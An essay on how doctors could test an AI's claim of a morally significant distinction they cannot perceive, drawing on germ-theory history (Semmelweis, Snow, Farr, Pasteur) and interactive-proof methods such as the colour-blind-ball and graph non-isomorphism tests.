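# Testing moral distinctions humans cannot understand through predictions they can check

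## A moral distinction only the AI can draw

People normally check a moral claim by examining the cases it concerns. A nurse who thinks two treatments differ morally might point out that one patient agreed to the treatment and the other did not, and colleagues can judge whether that matters. An AI system could make a moral claim that nobody can check this way. It might sort situations that look identical to every human into two kinds and say that one kind is wrong. One response is to test the distinction indirectly. People ask what visible events it should lead to, look for those events, and question the AI for contradictions, much as doctors tested germ theory by its effects on disease before they could see the germs. But a correct prediction shows that the AI was right about a fact, and it is unclear how much that supports its claim about right and wrong.

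AI systems already draw factual distinctions that trained people cannot. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance at telling a man's retinal photograph from a woman's. Neural networks do far better. The best one in the paper's comparison learned from almost 1.8 million images and has an "area under the curve" of 0.97, which means that if it scores one man's photograph and one woman's, it ranks the pair correctly about 97% of the time. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* documents other networks that recognise a patient's recorded race from X-rays and scans, although human experts know of no obvious sign of it there. In both cases researchers could check the network's answers against patients' records, but hospitals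 keep no record of which operations were morally wrong.

### The hospital example

Suppose a hospital gives an AI the complete recordings of brain waves, heart rate, blood chemistry and drug doses from its sedated operations. The AI sorts the operations into two kinds, K and L. The doctors compare the two groups on every measurement they understand and find no difference. The AI still claims that K ought to be avoided, and tells the staff how to get L instead by adjusting the timing of the drugs for each patient. The adjustment costs some money and takes some time.

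The example has two versions. In the first, K patients later have nightmares and avoid hospitals, and L patients do not. In the second, no patient ever notices or regrets anything. K patients wake up content, go home, and would happily have the same sedation again. The AI still claims that K ought to be avoided.

Real anaesthesia comes close to both. Anaesthetists often give a drug that paralyses the muscles, so a patient who was partly awake could not show it. In the isolated forearm technique, they keep that drug out of one arm and ask the patient to respond with it. The review *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 apparently anaesthetised patients (34.8%) responded at some point. Far fewer people remember being awake. *Magnitude and Associated Factors of Awareness with Recall under General Anesthesia* (Tamire, Demelash and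 colleagues, 2019) gives a rate of 0.1–0.2% for low-risk patients, and lists nightmares, anxiety and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among the consequences. These figures come from different groups of patients, and a hand movement does not establish what the patient felt. Still, the gap is so wide that most patients who respond very probably remember nothing afterwards. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* makes the general point that later reports in anaesthesia research depend on memory as well as on the patient's state at the time. It is therefore medically possible for a patient to be in a bad state and have no complaint afterwards. In the invented example, the doctors also lack a test like the isolated forearm technique.

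### Two claims in one verdict

The AI's verdict on K contains a reality claim and an importance claim. The reality claim is that operations of kinds K and L differ, although humans cannot tell them apart. The importance claim is that this difference affects what people ought to do.

A doctor can accept that the AI has detected a real difference and still reject the claim that it matters morally. For example, the AI may have detected which of two factories made the sedative, a real difference that is hidden from the staff but has no moral importance. Similarly, the retina networks detect a real difference between photographs, but nobody infers that people with one kind of eye deserve better treatment.

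Conversely, a doctor can coherently accept the AI's moral judgment while doubting that the difference it reports exists. Because a difference that does not exist cannot matter, the doctor can grant only that if some sedated patients really do undergo something of the sort the AI has in mind, the hospital ought to prevent it. The same doctor may suspect that the labels K and L are noise or that a faulty sensor produces them.

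Suppose someone swaps the labels, so that every K becomes an L and every L a K. The reality claim doesn't change, because the two kinds still differ just as much. But the moral advice reverses, and the hospital must now avoid the operations it was supposed to prefer. People therefore cannot learn which kind to avoid from evidence that the difference exists, however strong that evidence is.

### Bridge premises

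In the first version the doctors can get from facts to advice, because they already believe that needless suffering is bad. A value like this, which people already accept and which links a visible effect to right and wrong, is a bridge premise. With it they can argue as follows:

1. Sedation of kind K causes nightmares and a lasting fear of hospitals, and kind L does not.
2. Needless suffering is bad, and people have a reason to prevent it. (This is the bridge premise.)
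3. The hospital could use L instead at a modest cost.
4. So the hospital has a reason to avoid K.

Nobody has to understand K to follow this argument. The doctors do need good evidence for its first line, which is a causal claim, because K patients might simply be more anxious people who would have slept badly anyway. But the argument relies very little on the AI's own moral judgment, since the AI only detected K and the doctors supplied the value judgment. If the AI's reason for avoiding K concerned something in the operation itself, the argument does not address that reason. A pill that prevented the nightmares and the fear would make the first line false, and the patients would then be in the second version of the example.

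The second version has no first line. Many people believe that pain matters even when the patient forgets it, and that value would serve as a bridge premise if someone could show that K involves pain, but the doctors have no measurement that shows this. They might still find a visible difference between K and L, such as a faint pattern in the brain waves, but hold no value that applies to it. Whether an importance claim could be true without any link to what people already value depends on what moral claims are, and philosophers disagree about that.

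### How far K might lie beyond human understanding

The doctors may be capable of seeing the difference and simply not have noticed it yet. There is a precedent in chess. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from its internal representations, checked that another AI could learn them, and compared them with human games to pick out the new ones. Then they gave four of the world's top grandmasters example positions to study, and all four improved on their earlier performance. The sample is small, but even a few successes show that human experts can learn a concept that was foreign to them. If K is like that, doctors will eventually see it for themselves and can judge its importance directly.

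People can explain other distinctions only in part. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical model that uses 42 features of the retina which people can name and measure, such as the angles of the blood vessels. The model identifies the sex of people over 40 with 80.4% accuracy, and a doctor can state its findings, for example that women's optic discs are more oval and their vessels run closer to the centre of vision. The neural networks reach up to 97%. The difference of about 17 points is not an exact measure of what people cannot explain, because the figures come from different photographs and very different amounts of training data. The network that Delavari and colleagues trained on about 2,000 images of diabetic eyes, for example, reached an area under the curve of only 0.75.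 Some of what the networks detect does remain unexplained, though, and attention maps, which highlight the regions a network relies on, have not revealed what it is.

Or K might be a distinction that no human could ever grasp. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a paper on how researchers explain the inner workings of neural networks, defines this case with sets. Let $C_M$ be the concepts a machine understands and $C_H$ those its human interpreter understands. Then $C_M \setminus C_H$ contains the concepts that only the machine has. Humans could acquire some of them through effort, translation or good explanations. The rest, $C_A$, are "alien concepts", which nobody can effectively translate into human terms. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that some future being might have a property Z that raises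 its moral standing above ours and that we can no more conceive of than a sea turtle can understand cryptocurrency. He concedes that this is only an abstract possibility. Nobody could give an example of Z, because doing so would require conceiving of it. The 2025 paper also describes an opposing conjecture, which it calls Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some class is understandable to humans, given enough time and good enough aids. The paper doesn't argue that the conjecture is true, and it leaves the class to be defined in later work.

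We cannot tell from our present ignorance which of these cases K belongs to. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a surprising 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) still counted the general idea behind that move as something nobody had understood. People may or may not be able to learn it. The paper proposes coining new words for machine concepts, and notes that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. "K" is such a word. A test requires only that doctors can count K operations, compare them with L operations and argue about them, all of which they can do with no idea what K is.

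The part humans can't understand may also be in either claim. Doctors might learn to recognise K at a glance without understanding why it should matter, or they might understand the reason immediately ("these patients are in pain") but never learn to identify the patients.

### Trusting the AI, or ignoring it

The hospital could take the AI's word. If the AI is wrong, the hospital pays for a change that helps nobody, or one that moves patients from a harmless kind of sedation to a harmful kind. The hospital would never discover the second mistake, because no patient complains about either kind.

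The hospital also cannot count on its staff to sense bad advice. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five. Everyone first read advice for or against pushing. Among those who read a recommendation from ChatGPT with supporting arguments, 70% approved of pushing when the advice favoured it and 27% when the advice opposed it. Without the arguments, the figures were 77% and 23%, a change that was not statistically significant. The same chatbot therefore moved people towards opposite answers, whether or not it gave reasons. Advice attributed to "a moral advisor" had about the same effect. The experiment dates from May 2023 and used older ChatGPT text, but it measured how readers respond to advice, and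 there is little reason to think that readers have changed as fast as the chatbots.

Lu (2026) describes a similar theoretical dilemma in *Meta-ethics and AI*. If there are objective moral facts, an AI whose moral capacities far exceed ours is more likely than we are to discover them, which is a reason to defer to it. But if its goals have become alien to ours and we cannot follow how it reached them, deferring leaves us with no protection.

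Ignoring the AI is no safer, because if it is right, the hospital goes on subjecting patients to K. The forearm experiments show that ordinary observation can miss a state that matters. There is also some reason to take an AI's moral opinion seriously. The philosopher Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, judges current systems "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human", but distinguishes being able to recognise the right action from being disposed to take it. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, thinks it likely that AIs will come closer to the right moral answers than humans do, even if they never reach them all. These are two writers' judgments, and Lazar's rests largely on problems where a human reader can recognise a sensible answer, which a human reader can't do for K.

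A small calculation shows what is wrong with both policies. Let $p$ be the probability that K is the worse kind, $q$ the probability that L is, $h$ the harm to a patient who gets the worse kind, and $c$ the extra cost per patient of using L. Switching from K to L is worthwhile when

$$(p - q)\,h > c.$$

Someone who trusts the AI completely sets $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. Someone who ignores it sets $p = q$, and will never pay to switch, however great the harm might be. The inequality also exposes a danger in between. If the hospital lets the AI supply $h$ as well, a sufficiently dreadful description of K will outweigh any doubt about whether the description is true. (In the second version it is not even obvious that $h$ and $c$ belong on one scale.)

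### The two tests in outline

The hospital can use tests to set $p$ and $q$ from evidence. In one test, people check a prediction derived from the AI's claim. The AI labels the next 400 operations, and an outsider seals the list. The AI also predicts in writing what should follow, for example that K patients will report more nightmares three months later. Nurses who have not seen the labels interview every patient, and then the hospital opens the list and compares the reports with the prediction. The prediction also depends on other premises, such as that patients describe their dreams honestly, so if it fails, a premise may be false rather than the AI's claim.

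The other test is to question the AI for contradictions. An interviewer might describe one operation twice in different words to see whether the label changes, or ask whether K would still be wrong if it were the only way to save a life. If the AI answers that K is never acceptable and later recommends it for a short procedure, the interviewer knows that at least one of those answers is false, but not which. This test works equally well in both versions of the example. The interviewer learns less from a pass than from a failure, however, because an AI with a consistent but mistaken view of K could pass. Bentham's Bulldog observes that careful reflection may only make a set of beliefs more coherent without correcting a wrong starting point.

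Passing either sort of test can support a claim without proving it. Evidence supports a claim when it makes the claim more probable, and proves it only when the claim could no longer be false. Even strong support can leave a claim improbable. Suppose a doctor gave the AI's warning about K one chance in a hundred of being true, and raises that to one in ten after a striking prediction. The doctor has learned a great deal but should still think the warning is probably false. But if K would be a grave harm, choosing L would sacrifice little, and nothing suggests that L is the worse kind, one chance in ten may be enough to justify acting on the warning.

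## What germ theory's visible predictions proved

Doctors faced a similar problem with germ theory, which holds that microscopic organisms cause infectious diseases. Its supporters won much of their case by predicting who would fall ill and who would not. This precedent is encouraging, but the usual account oversimplifies it. The most famous tests concerned claims quite different from one another, one of which wasn't germ theory, and in the same years a false theory of disease also made predictions that came true.

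### The Vienna maternity clinics

In the 1840s the General Hospital of Vienna had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students worked in Clinic 1, midwives and their pupils in Clinic 2. Women in both clinics died of childbed fever, an infection that follows birth, but many more died in Clinic 1. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, reanalyzed the records that the physician Ignaz Semmelweis published in 1861. By their count, 2,117 of the 18,793 women in Clinic 1 (11.3%) died between July 1840 and October 1846.

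One popular explanation among many was an unhealthy influence in the atmosphere, which seemed to account for the winter peak in deaths. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times* mentions an official commission that blamed bad ventilation and dirty linen, among other things. Semmelweis, then an assistant physician in Clinic 1, tried having women give birth on their sides, as they did in Clinic 2, but the death rate stayed the same. Then in March 1847 his colleague Kolletschka died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed much the same damage as the bodies of the dead mothers. Semmelweis concluded that doctors, who attended autopsies while the midwives' pupils did not, were carrying "cadaverous particles" on their hands from the dissecting room to the delivery room.

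Nobody could see these particles, but if Semmelweis was right, destroying them should bring deaths in Clinic 1 down to about the level of Clinic 2. From mid-May 1847 he had the staff wash their hands in chlorine. Between June 1847 and February 1849, 122 of 6,189 women died, or 2.0%. In 1848, the only full calendar year of washing, the rate was 1.3% in both clinics.

From November 1846 to March 1847, before anyone washed in chlorine, the death rate in Clinic 1 had already dropped to 4.9%. Semmelweis pointed out that another doctor, Breit, held his post in those months, and that Breit and his students rarely did autopsies. In April 1847, Semmelweis's first full month back, the rate was 18.3%. This fits his theory, but he worked out the explanation afterwards, and a sceptic could reply that a rate that varied this much without chlorine might also have fallen without it. It would be harder for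 the sceptic to explain why the rate then stayed low for 21 months. Stang and colleagues also considered whether the hospital could have produced the drop by moving dying women to other wards. They find this unrealistic, because in 1848 it would have required about 360 extra transfers of women who then died, eight times the number of deaths that Clinic 1 recorded.

The result counts heavily against the atmosphere. Both clinics had the same weather and took in women on different days of the week, and washing one's hands does not change the air. (The clinics' patients were not quite alike, since healthier women were better at avoiding Clinic 1. That affects the comparison between the clinics more than the comparison of Clinic 1 with its own past.)

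But the result did not show what was on the doctors' hands, and Semmelweis got that wrong. He blamed decaying organic matter, at first from corpses and later also from living patients, such as a woman with a discharging cancer whom the staff examined shortly before deaths rose again in autumn 1847. He didn't think the matter was alive. About thirty years later, the chemist Louis Pasteur grew the bacterium *Streptococcus pyogenes* from the blood of a woman with childbed fever. Chlorine destroys decaying matter and also kills bacteria, so the hand-washing would have worked on either theory. Similarly, an AI's advice about K might help patients even though its account of what is wrong with K is mistaken.

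### Two water companies in the same streets

The London doctor John Snow proposed in 1849 that cholera spreads through a "morbid matter" that multiplies in the gut, leaves the body in the patient's discharges and infects whoever swallows it. He could not show anyone this matter. Most doctors thought people caught cholera by breathing foul air. The two theories were hard to tell apart by comparing clean districts with filthy ones because, with air and water, "the impurity of one commonly implies the impurity of both", according to an official report on the 1854 epidemic quoted in *A Rivalry of Foulness* (Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues, 1998).

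In parts of south London, however, people breathed the same air and drank different water. The Lambeth Company had recently moved its intake up the Thames, above the city's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company still pumped from the river at Battersea. The companies had once competed for customers, so their pipes ran down the same streets, and a house often had different water from the houses on either side. Snow argued in *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* (1856) that if water was responsible, households with the cleaner water should get the whole benefit, and neighbours who drank Southwark and Vauxhall water should die at the same rate as people in districts supplied only by that company.

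Snow went from house to house to find out which company supplied each home with a death. When residents didn't know, he could test the water for salt, because the tide made Southwark and Vauxhall's water much saltier than Lambeth's. In the first four weeks he traced 286 deaths to houses with Southwark and Vauxhall water and 14 to houses with Lambeth water. Allowing for the number of customers, the death rate was more than thirteen times as high with the dirtier Southwark and Vauxhall water. Over the whole epidemic the rates were 160 and 27 per 10,000, or about six to one. The other half of the prediction roughly held. In the first seven weeks, Southwark and Vauxhall customers died at a rate of 47 per 10,000 where the supplies were mixed and 59 where the company had almost no competition.

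Snow's evidence was weaker when he first published it in 1855. Eyler (2001), in *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies*, explains that Snow did not yet know how many houses each company served in the mixed streets. He therefore compared all the customers of one company with all the customers of the other, although their districts also differed in wealth, housing and height above the river. A reviewer, E. A. Parkes, noticed this problem, and Snow's 1856 paper filled most of the gap in the data. A separate inquiry by the General Board of Health found a smaller but still large difference of 125 against 37 deaths per 10,000, a ratio of about three and a half to one. Snow attributed the smaller difference to errors clerks made when matching lists of deaths to lists of addresses, since most random errors would move a death from the company with many deaths to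 the company with few. Coleman (2020), in *Re-Evaluating John Snow's 1856 South London Study*, defends the 1856 analysis against the charge that it contains serious conceptual mistakes.

So it was very hard to go on blaming the neighbourhood's air, but the air inside people's homes could still be blamed. William Farr, the chief statistician at the General Register Office, which recorded the country's deaths, pointed out that polluted water gives off vapour from taps and cisterns, so a family might breathe in the poison at home. As Eyler observes, the south London figures established only that customers of the dirtier company were in greater danger, and nobody had shown how the water harmed them.

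### Pasteur's public trial

When Pasteur gave his famous demonstration in 1881, microscopists could already see the anthrax bacterium, but not the protection that a dose of weakened bacteria was supposed to give an animal. Pasteur said he could produce that protection, and the Agricultural Society of Melun offered him sixty sheep to prove it. The trial took place at Pouilly-le-Fort, on the farm of a veterinarian named Rossignol who, according to *Experimentation du virus charbonneux* (2002), was sceptical of germ theory.

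Pasteur, in *Vaccinating for Anthrax on a Large Scale and Successfully*, reprints the agreement for his experiment. He would vaccinate 25 sheep twice, leave 25 unvaccinated and then inject all fifty with virulent anthrax. The agreement stated that the unvaccinated sheep would all die and the vaccinated sheep would all resist. Another ten sheep would receive nothing, for comparison. Pasteur admitted that the prediction showed "a boldness in prophesying that only a brilliant success could warrant". According to the 1882 report *E. Pasteur's Experiments on Charbon*, he even named the day. The society later swapped two of the sheep for goats and added ten cattle, about which he was more cautious.

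Pasteur's team gave the virulent injections on 31 May. On 2 June all the vaccinated animals were healthy. Twenty-one unvaccinated sheep and the unvaccinated goat were dead, and the other three sheep in the unvaccinated group died later that day. The four unvaccinated cattle survived but had fever and large swellings, while the six vaccinated cattle had no symptoms.

Luck is not a serious explanation of this. Suppose the vaccine did nothing and 25 of the fifty sheep and goats were going to die anyway. There are

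$$\binom{50}{25} \approx 1.26 \times 10^{14}$$

ways to choose which 25, and only one of them matches Pasteur's prediction. Nor could the farm be to blame, because under the agreement the two groups shared the stables. The team also injected vaccinated and unvaccinated animals alternately, which made it unlikely that one group got a weaker dose.

The crowd could therefore conclude that the vaccine worked, but not that Pasteur knew why. He believed that exposure to oxygen weakened the bacteria enough for use in a vaccine. The article *Louis Pasteur* describes how Toussaint, a rival, had already treated anthrax bacteria with phenol, an antiseptic, and tested them on 26 sheep, of which 22 resisted the disease. Pasteur was astonished, and wrote in a letter printed in *Wanted, an Anthrax vaccine* that the discovery "overturns all the ideas I had on viruses, vaccines etc." When his own assistants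 tried an antiseptic, he forbade them to publish until they had found a way to do it with oxygen. Yet for the trial at Pouilly-le-Fort they used a vaccine that his assistant Chamberland had weakened with an antiseptic, potassium dichromate. Pasteur's account of the trial doesn't mention this, but it means that the success of his bold prediction was no evidence for the oxygen theory.

### A false theory that fitted the figures

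Semmelweis and Pasteur were at least right about part of the cause. Farr's work on cholera is more troubling because its striking results came from a theory whose central idea was false. Farr held that epidemic diseases come mostly from rotting organic matter, which gives off particles that people breathe in. London's low ground, beside a river full of sewage, had the most rotting matter, and the particles would thin out as they rose. His theory therefore implied that cholera would be deadliest at the bottom of the river basin and become less deadly with height, quickly at first and then more slowly.

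The London deaths of 1849 followed just this pattern. In his report of 1852, which survives in extracts as the General Register Office's *Atmosphere, Thames water, and elevation*, Farr gave it as a formula:

$$C = C' \, \frac{e' + a}{e + a}$$

Here $C$ is the number of cholera deaths per 10,000 people at a height of $e$ feet above the Thames at high water, $C'$ is the number at another height $e'$, and $a$ is a constant, which Farr set at 12.8 feet. Put more simply, the death rate multiplied by $(e + 12.8)$ comes out about the same everywhere. Farr even had an interpretation of the constant, namely that Londoners live and sleep on average about 13 feet above the ground. Eyler gives his results:

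| Height above high water (feet) | Deaths per 10,000, observed | Deaths per 10,000, from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 177 | 174 |
| 10 | 102 | 99 |
| 30 | 65 | 53 |
| 50 | 34 | 34 |
| 70 | 27 | 27 |
| 90 | 22 | 22 |
| 100 | 17 | 20 |
| 350 | 7 | 6 |

The fit is less impressive than it looks because Farr derived the curve from the same deaths it describes. The bad-air theory gave him a reason to expect a decline, but it did not predict the number 12.8. The law did hold up on new figures, however. *Law of Cholera*, a note of 1854, reports that a doctor in Liverpool found the same relation when he grouped that city's districts by height, although it did not hold for single districts that differed by only two or three feet. For the next London epidemic, the figures in *Results of the Cholera in 1854* imply a death rate of about 122 per 10,000 on the marshy ground by the river and 10 per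 10,000 at eighty feet and above. *Law of Cholera* suggests that an insurer could have used the law in 1849 to set cholera premiums for 1854.

The theory made other successful predictions. *Against Selective Realism(s)* (Tulodziecki, 2016) describes how the chemist Robert Angus Smith looked for organic matter in the air of Manchester and found most of it in the districts with the highest death rates, as the theory implied. Tulodziecki uses the case against philosophers who treat successful predictions as a sign of truth. They usually reply that when a false theory predicts well, the parts that led to the prediction were true. Tulodziecki answers that the parts that led to this prediction were rotting matter as the source of disease and air as its carrier, and that germ theory kept neither.

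That may be too strong for the elevation law. The weaker belief that something harmful from filth collects on low ground also predicts more cholera there, and that belief is roughly true. But its truth gives little support to Farr's own theory. A Londoner in 1852 who took the close fit as proof of bad air would have been wrong, and nothing in the table would have revealed the mistake.

### Why Farr's law fitted, and how the theories came apart

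Farr's elevation law fitted largely because lower districts tended to have dirtier water. According to his own report, cholera killed 15 people in 10,000 in the six districts that drew their water from the Thames well upstream, at Kew and Hammersmith. It killed 123 in 10,000 in the twelve that drew it from the dirty stretch between Battersea and Waterloo Bridge, and these included most of London's lowest districts. Westminster, which was also low but had a different company's water, had the lowest death rate of the nine lowest districts. Snow had argued in 1849 that height affected cholera in London only through the drinking water. He should therefore have expected the elevation law too, so it was not evidence for Farr's theory over his.

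"Only" may have been an exaggeration. Bingham, Verlander and Cheal (2004), in *John Snow, William Farr and the 1849 outbreak of cholera*, reanalysed Farr's data on 38 districts with a statistical method unavailable to Farr. Height, water supply and local poverty each had its own effect, and they argue that the effect of water most deserved further study. The 1849 figures probably can't settle the matter, because there are so few districts and the causes overlap so much.

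To decide between the theories, people needed places where the water was bad and the air was not, or the reverse. The mixed streets of south London were one such place. Snow's paper also includes whole sub-districts where the theories predicted different results. Two poor, crowded ones beside the river, with mostly Lambeth water, lost 27 and 42 people per 10,000 to cholera in 1854. Clapham and Battersea were thinly populated and more genteel but had Southwark and Vauxhall water, and they lost 103 and 162. Farr took this seriously and added polluted water to his list of carriers, but he did not abandon the air theory.

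Eyler regards the 1866 epidemic as the decisive case for Farr. Very high mortality appeared only among customers of the East London Waterworks Company, especially those supplied from its reservoir at Old Ford. Farr publicised this and pressed for an investigation, which found that the company had been illegally pumping water from a reservoir contaminated with sewage. The company then changed its supply, which Farr thought explained the outbreak's sudden end. He now concluded that air, sewer vapour and personal contact together accounted for at most five deaths per 10,000 across London, and that water had determined the course of the epidemic. Pasteur's work on fermentation had also made living agents of disease easier to believe in. But Farr never dropped his elevation law, and he included modified versions of it in his reports on both later epidemics.

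The hospital would have to look for the same sort of case. Suppose K patients do report more nightmares, as the AI predicted, but most K operations happen to take place at night, when patients sleep badly afterwards anyway. The prediction has come true, and it supports the AI's explanation no more than the dull one. The doctors would learn more from K operations carried out in the morning. (How much a success is worth depends on how likely it was if the claim were false.)

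### Two differences from the moral case

Everyone in these disputes already agreed that death from disease is bad. Semmelweis's critics doubted his particles, but they agreed that mothers' survival mattered. Once the causal claim was secure, the advice to wash one's hands followed from that shared value, so the prediction never had to support the value itself. If K causes nightmares, the hospital also has a shared value to use as a bridge premise. If no K patient ever regrets anything, the precedent doesn't help the doctors, because nobody in it used a successful prediction to show that something is bad.

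In Pasteur's trial, his team deliberately killed 24 sheep and a goat. He correctly predicted which animals would die, but the spectators could learn nothing from this about whether his team had a moral right to kill them.

The other difference is that germs eventually became visible, and people came to understand what they do. Pasteur grew the streptococcus, and in 1884 the physician Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes cholera. In hindsight, we can say that Snow was close to the truth, Semmelweis had the right remedy but the wrong cause, and Farr's curve mostly reflected the water supply. Eyler quotes a historian's remark that modern readers fill the gaps in Snow's reasoning with "the comforting knowledge that Snow was, after all, right". If no human could ever grasp the distinction K, nobody will have that knowledge when reading the AI's predictions.

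Indirect tests are still useful. They helped change Farr's mind about water by 1866, eighteen years before Koch's discovery. But they can only separate explanations that have different visible consequences, and only if somebody has thought of both. Washing hands with chlorine would be expected to work whether the cause was decaying matter, as Semmelweis believed, or bacteria, so its success could not have shown him that he was wrong. Bacteriologists corrected his mistake because they could see the bacteria, but if the AI makes a similar mistake about K, people may never be able to correct it.

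## Showing that a hidden difference is real

Doctors may never learn to see K, but they can test whether the AI detects any difference between K and L. They withhold a fact that the AI could work out only by detecting the difference, then ask the AI for it. Cryptographers illustrate this method with the example of a colour-blind man and two balls.

### The colour-blind man and the two balls

The man holds two balls that look exactly alike to him. A friend tells him that one is red and the other green, and he suspects that she is making it up. He tosses a coin twenty times in another room, writes down the results, and then tests her:

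1. He shows her the balls, one in each hand.
2. He puts his hands behind his back. If the next toss on his list is heads, he swaps the balls. If it is tails, he leaves them where they are.
3. He shows her the balls again and asks whether he swapped them.
4. He notes whether she was right and goes on to the next toss.

If the balls have different colours, she will be right every time. If they are identical, she sees the same thing whether he swapped them or not, so she has a probability of 1/2 of being right, however clever she is. The tosses are independent, so a guesser survives $n$ rounds with probability

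$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n = \frac{1}{2^n}.$$

That is 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds and 1 in 1,048,576 for twenty. The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* describes a similar test for a woman who says she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. It has 50 rounds, and a guesser would survive them less than once in a thousand trillion attempts. (These are the chances of passing if there is no difference. The probability that there is no difference, given a pass, also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand.)

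The friend doesn't need a perfect score. A guesser gets at least 18 of 20 right with probability 211/1,048,576, or about 1 in 5,000. But the man has to fix the number of rounds in advance, because a guesser who can start over after every failure will eventually reach 18 by luck.

The man already knows the correct answer to each question he asks, and learns only that his friend knows it too. He doesn't learn which ball is red, or even that the balls differ in colour. If one ball had a small scratch that he had never noticed, she could use it to pass the test just as easily.

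### Two graphs with different structures

*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) gives an exact mathematical version of this test, in which scratches cannot help. A graph here is a set of points with lines joining some of them, such as a map of who is friends with whom. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one gives exactly the other.

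Someone who knows that two graphs are isomorphic can prove it by giving the renaming, which anyone can check. Proving that no renaming works is harder. Two graphs of only 20 points have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible renamings, and Goldreich and colleagues knew of no way to write a short proof for every non-isomorphic pair. *Graph Isomorphism* (Xiao, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) still lists deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic among the problems with no known polynomial-time method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the graphs' size.

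Suppose a very powerful computer, the prover, claims that the graphs $G_0$ and $G_1$ are not isomorphic. A person with an ordinary computer, the verifier, can test the claim as follows:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin $m$ times and records the results as $a_1, \dots, a_m$, each of them 0 or 1.
2. For each toss, the verifier takes the graph $G_{a_i}$, renames its points at random, and sends the result, $H_i$, to the prover.
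3. For each $H_i$, the prover replies with a number $b_i$, meaning "this one came from $G_{b_i}$".
4. The verifier accepts the claim if $b_i = a_i$ every time, and otherwise rejects it.

If the graphs really do differ in structure, each $H_i$ matches only one of them, so a prover with enough computing power always passes. If they are isomorphic, a random renaming of $G_0$ is exactly as likely to produce any given graph as a random renaming of $G_1$. Seeing $H_i$ then gives the prover no information about the toss:

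$$\Pr(a_i = 1 \mid H_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The prover therefore passes with probability at most $2^{-m}$, whatever it does.

This guarantee needs three things from the verifier: fair and independent tosses, a renaming that is equally likely to be any of the possible ones, and secrecy. If the verifier left some of the old names in place, the prover might recognise the original graph from them, as the friend might recognise a scratched ball. A prover who saw the tosses could simply repeat them. (Other protocols do work with public coin tosses. For graphs, *Interactive proofs* describes one in which the prover shows that renaming the two graphs produces twice as many different results as it would if they were isomorphic.)

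The verifier does not have to trust the prover or assume that the prover's computing power is limited. The test would still be sound even if someone found a fast way to compare graphs, though the verifier would then no longer need a prover.

### Sorting the sedation records again

The hospital can run a similar test with K and L. The AI labels 400 recordings of operations, half of them as K, and an outsider locks the labels away. The outsider then removes names and dates from the recordings, shuffles them, and has a copy of the AI with no memory of the first session label them again. If the labels were random, the two sets of labels would agree on about 200 recordings, and they would agree on 240 or more only about once in 25,000 attempts. So even 60% agreement would be good evidence that the labels depend on something in the recordings.

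But that conclusion is very weak, because a program that labelled a recording K whenever it contained an odd number of heartbeats would also agree with itself 400 times out of 400. The balls in the colour-blind man's test were alike in every way he could check, whereas recordings of two patients differ in thousands of ways, so an AI can always find something to sort them by. The man also knew the right answers from his coin tosses, while the outsider knows only what the AI answered last time.

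The AI could therefore pass without detecting a difference of the kind it claims. Some ways this could happen are easy to guard against:

| What the AI might be using | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|
| A time stamp, if most K operations took place in the afternoon | Delete the time stamps, and compare K and L operations from the same hours |
| A mark left by one make of monitor | Compare recordings from the same monitor, then repeat the test at another hospital |
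| The batch or factory of the sedative | Compare K and L operations within one batch |
| Some quirk by which it recognises each file | Use a different part of each recording the second time |
| Hints from the staff, or the order of the files | Have someone who has not seen the labels run the test, and shuffle the files at random |

Deleting a time stamp may not remove all information about the time of day, because body temperature and heart rate also vary with it. The doctors can check for this by seeing how well a simple program predicts the AI's labels from only routine facts about each operation, such as its hour, room and sedative batch. If the program gets 95% of the labels right, K may be little more than a name for afternoon operations in a particular room.

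The graph test avoids this problem because random renaming destroys every clue except the structure in dispute. The hospital needs to change the recordings in a way that does the same, but the doctors don't know what K is, so they can't tell which changes would leave it intact. They can ask the AI to say so beforehand. If it says that K lasts the whole operation and that any good set of sensors would pick it up, the doctors can have it label each operation twice, from the odd and then the even minutes or from two separate sets of sensors, and check whether the labels match. The rule about heartbeats would fail this test. A rule about the room would still pass, so the doctors would also have to compare operations in the same room.

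An advance commitment also makes a failure more informative. If the AI's labels stop agreeing once the outsider has cleaned the files, the original labels may have depended on a time stamp, or the cleaning may have removed the evidence of K. If the AI had approved the cleaned files in advance, it could not use the second explanation.

The hospital could also set the right answers itself, at random. The AI says that staff can produce L by adjusting the timing of the drugs, so they could toss a coin before each operation to decide whether to make the adjustment. The AI would then label each operation from the recording, without seeing the drug log. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on the patient, the hour or the room, none of these would help the AI guess. If it labelled far more of the adjusted operations L than of the others, the adjustment must have changed something in the recordings.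 However, the AI might only be detecting the effect of drug timing on the pulse, which no doctor would have doubted.

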